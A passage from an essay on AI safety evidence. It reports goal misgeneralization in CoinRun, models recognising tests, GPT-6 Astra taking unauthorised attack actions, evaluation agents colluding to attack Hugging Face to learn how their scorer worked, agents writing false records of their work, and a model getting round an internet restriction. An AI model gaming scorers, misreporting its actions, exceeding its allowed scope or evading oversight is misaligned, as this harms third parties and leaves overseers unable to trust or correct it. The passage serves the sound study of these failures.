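The program mentioned earlier, which learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, was playing CoinRun, a simple video game with obstacles and enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

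The researchers counted these cases separately from those in which an agent died or got stuck. An agent that avoids every obstacle and runs past the coin is still skilled but is pursuing a different goal. This experiment really took place, unlike the one in the Army story, but the problem was similar: the coin and the end of the level had appeared together in training, as the tanks and the clouds did in the story.

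Testers who used only the training levels would have seen nothing wrong, and even those who moved the coin could have mistaken the agent's score for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava. It picked up coins that happened to be in its way and didn't look for the others.

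Agents made the mistake less often when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

CoinRun supports the later argument about how such failures arise, because a change of context revealed a goal that nobody had intended. It also partly supports the earlier argument, since the researchers found the fault without causing harm and knew how to reduce it. But they found it only because they could create the new context themselves. Nobody can give a weak system a superintelligence's options to see what it would do with them. Researchers can tell a system that it has such options, but the result then depends on whether the system treats the claim as true.

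### Models that recognise a test

An agent in CoinRun cannot detect that it is being tested, but a language model may. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model reasoned about being in a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run. They also found that when models thought they were being tested, they were less likely to act covertly, for instance by withholding information they should have shared.

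How badly this distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises it. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1 per cent when it recognises a test:

| Tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the testers measure |
|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% |
| 20.6% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 1.9% |

With these invented rates of misbehaviour, tests would still reveal most of the problem if a model recognised 20.6 per cent of them. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the true rate of recognition could be higher. A model that recognised 90 per cent of its tests would look about five times safer than it was.

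Recognition may also make a model behave worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and then took it anyway, for example because it believed the action was harmless.

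AISI said that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour. A model that believes its targets are imaginary might attack them more readily than real ones. But the model was still disobeying its instructions, and the rise in such behaviour from one model to the next is the kind of warning Yudkowsky expected in 2001.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI evaluation did harm outside the laboratory. The company was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts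 AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety non-profits.

The investigators concluded that the agents attacked a company mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, and they wanted to learn how to get round that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

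The incident resembles the failure after a change of context that Yudkowsky described in 2008, except that the agents could do new things because there were many of them and they could communicate, rather than because they were more intelligent. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which people testing one agent at a time could hardly have observed. Agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

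Milder failures came first. According to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), the typical known case six months earlier was a single agent that edited a test or opened a forbidden answer file. The agents in the July attack made little effort to hide from people and left more than 70,000 messages and files. Yudkowsky correctly predicted in 2001 that minor failures would appear before a serious one, but he found this reassuring because he expected the AI to regard its mistakes as mistakes. That reason doesn't apply here, because some of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so any correction had to come from people.

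Cotra thinks the attack may be the last clear warning. In her personal view, it was more than halfway from the earlier cheating to a full AI takeover, which would begin with AI systems taking over the company that runs them. There is no agreed way to measure that distance, so others may reasonably think the attack was much less far along. There is more evidence for her fear that later agents will be better at hiding what they do. About 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done. The ones they found were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people would rely on the same records.

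People may struggle to understand a failure even after they know about it. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and their inquiry covered mainly one week of activity. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that there was too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it if it had. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

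### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

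As Yudkowsky's earlier argument predicts, the model's fault showed in tests and the company didn't release the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. If the same training produces both the persistence and the unauthorised actions, a company that wants more useful agents will keep seeing this failure and have many chances to study it.

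The decision is weaker evidence about faults that tests miss. If OpenAI now retrains the model until it passes, passing becomes a proxy for staying within its authority. The model may learn to respect its limits in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. A company may also release a model despite seeing a fault. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, relying partly on safeguards that were absent from AISI's tests.

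OpenAI seems to have become faster at noticing trouble. On 20 September, another of its models, which was supposed to have no internet access, got round a restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then halted other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

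But this failure, like the one in July, reached the outside world before anyone had released the model. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument rests on the assumption that mistakes made in a laboratory stay there. That was a fair assumption about a program on a researcher's computer, but a poor one about agents that need outside software and can get onto the internet.

### Evidence that would settle more

None of these systems could have overpowered its makers, so none could show whether a system would behave well only until it gained that ability. The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed, so a developer that has caught ten faults may still have missed the most serious one.

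Researchers can partly overcome this problem by planting a fault and asking others to find it. In an Anthropic study published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could question the model but, unlike the others, had no access to its internal workings or training data. One study of one planted objective can't establish a general success rate, but the result fits Yudkowsky's advice to look for evidence beyond outward behaviour. Repeating the exercise with models that are increasingly good at hiding their objectives would be more informative.

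Investigators could also trace real failures back through a model's training. METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Developers often save copies of a model at different stages of training. If milder forms of a failure nearly always turned up in the earlier copies, that would be good evidence for the 2001 argument, at least for systems of this kind. A serious failure with no milder form in any earlier copy would favour the 2008 argument.

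The most useful evidence would be a forecast like Fermi's. Researchers would have to predict how capable a model must be, or how many agents must work together, before a particular failure appears, and be right about several new systems. That would give them some reason to trust the same method on a system too dangerous to test by letting it fail.
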